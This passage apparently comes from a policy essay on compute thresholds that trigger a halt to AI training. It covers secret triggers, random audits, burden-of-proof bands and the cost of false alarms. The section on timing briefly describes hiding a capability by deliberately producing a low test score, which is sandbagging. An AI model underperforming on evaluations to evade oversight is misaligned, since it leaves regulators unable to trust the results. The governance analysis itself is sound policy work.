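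A clause based on effect would cover more, because it would apply to any model that performed as well as models over the trigger, however the developer had trained it. The Commission's power to designate smaller models works this way, and the Act lists criteria for officials to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. The drawback is legal uncertainty, since officials would have to decide what counts as equivalent. The arms treaties suggest that a vague word in such a clause could cause years of argument, so a halt agreement should name the tests that settle the question. Even then, the clause would mainly restrain companies, because no court could make a state accept the result.

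### Secret triggers

Developers can't cluster just below a trigger if they don't know where it is. The earlier hypothetical example, in which each tenfold increase in compute is worth $1 billion and a halt costs $500 million, shows the effect secrecy would have.

Suppose officials pick the trigger at random from a tenfold range, with every doubling within the range equally likely to contain it. A developer with a planned run inside that range could halve the run, but it would lose $300 million of value to cut its chance of a halt by 30 percentage points, a reduction worth only $150 million. Rearranging the run to save half of the lost value doesn't pay either, because the developer would still lose $150 million and spend another $50 million on the rearrangement.

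Secrecy would therefore stop the gaming in this example, but developers would also stop limiting the size of their runs. That may be acceptable for a conditional halt, which relies on accurate readings to show when everyone should stop, but it would defeat a ceiling, which is meant to keep runs small. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make developers shrink their runs again.

If the trigger is secret, companies can't tell whether they are complying, and a rival government might suspect that officials moved the number after seeing a result. The parties could reduce this suspicion by fixing the number in advance and leaving a sealed copy with someone they both trust. But a developer that trained a large model without setting off a halt would still learn that the trigger was higher than the level its model had reached. It seems better to publish the trigger and keep the test questions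 secret, as evaluators already have to do.

### Random audits

Audits deter evasion if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. In the same example, with a $500 million penalty for proven evasion, rearranging a run becomes unprofitable once the chance of discovery reaches about 40%. If an audit uncovers evasion four times out of five, the regulator would have to audit half of all runs. With a $2 billion penalty, a 10% chance would be enough, and the regulator could audit one run in eight.

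Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest spot checks that compare test scores with declared compute. They also suggest estimating chip-hours from the electricity used in training and comparing the estimate with the developer's own figures. These checks are good for choosing whom to audit, but they can't expose a careful fraud because most of the information still comes from the developer. The audit itself therefore needs access to the chip logs or the hardware.

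Random audits make the most sense well below the trigger, where there are too many training runs to inspect them all. Near the trigger, there are few enough developers to inspect every one. The inspection quota and vetoes in the draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would rule out a truly random audit of the United States or China.

### The burden of proof near the threshold

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. A halt rule could apply a similar presumption to runs reported slightly below the threshold. If the accepted error is 30%, a run reported at between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations may have crossed it. The rule could treat every run in that range as over the threshold unless the developer opened its chip logs and data records to an inspector. The developer already has this evidence,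 so it could prove its case much more easily than a regulator could disprove it.

Developers might then cluster just below 7.7 × 10²⁴. But an honest developer that entered the band would face only an inspection, and the earlier example suggests that few developers would go to much trouble to avoid a burden of that size.

Developers should have to prove only facts that records can settle, such as how many operations a run used and whether it used a teacher model. Heim and Koessler point out that it is very hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. Requiring developers to prove that their models were harmless would in effect prohibit training within the band.

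Timing is another difficulty. Erben, Negele and colleagues note that before training there is no model to test, though a developer could compare its plans with similar existing models. In a more demanding option they mention, the developer uses early results to predict the full model's score, and the regulator adds requirements if the predictions are poor. This would show whether the developer understood what it was building, but a developer that wanted to hide a capability could predict a low score and then deliberately produce one, so an independent evaluator would have to run the final tests.

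### The cost of a mistaken halt

Each of these measures makes a halt more likely, even when nothing is wrong. Suppose 5 out of 100 training runs are dangerous. With the invented error rates, the either-one rule would catch between four and five of them and raise a false alarm on about nine harmless runs, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a mistaken halt would cost. The choice can still be written as a simple comparison. If p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the harm a justified halt prevents and C is the cost of a mistaken one, halting is worthwhile when

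p > C / (C + L)

If stopping one developer costs $500 million and the harm is $50 billion, officials should halt when p is above about 1%. If the same alarm stops thirty developers at a total cost of $15 billion, p has to be above 23%. People who fear a much larger catastrophe would halt at a much lower p, and most disagreements about how sensitive a trigger should be are about L, the size of the harm.

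Barnett's analysis gives a reason to accept more false alarms than false reassurances. He classifies both developing and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Developers can resume training after a mistaken halt. But a mistaken halt could still do lasting damage, since governments that had stopped their companies for nothing might leave the agreement or ignore the next alarm.

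A collective halt could also tempt developers to cause a false alarm. The leading company might gain from an inflated reading because a halt would preserve its lead. Rule-makers should therefore check suspiciously high readings as well as low ones, especially when developers report their own.

Heim and Koessler suggest attaching cheaper and less final requirements to cruder indicators, and letting regulators lift precautions that prove unnecessary. If a halt followed this approach, an alarm from one indicator could pause a single developer's run until evaluators had tested the model. A halt for all developers would require an alarm from a second indicator that the same concealment or inflated reading could not have affected.
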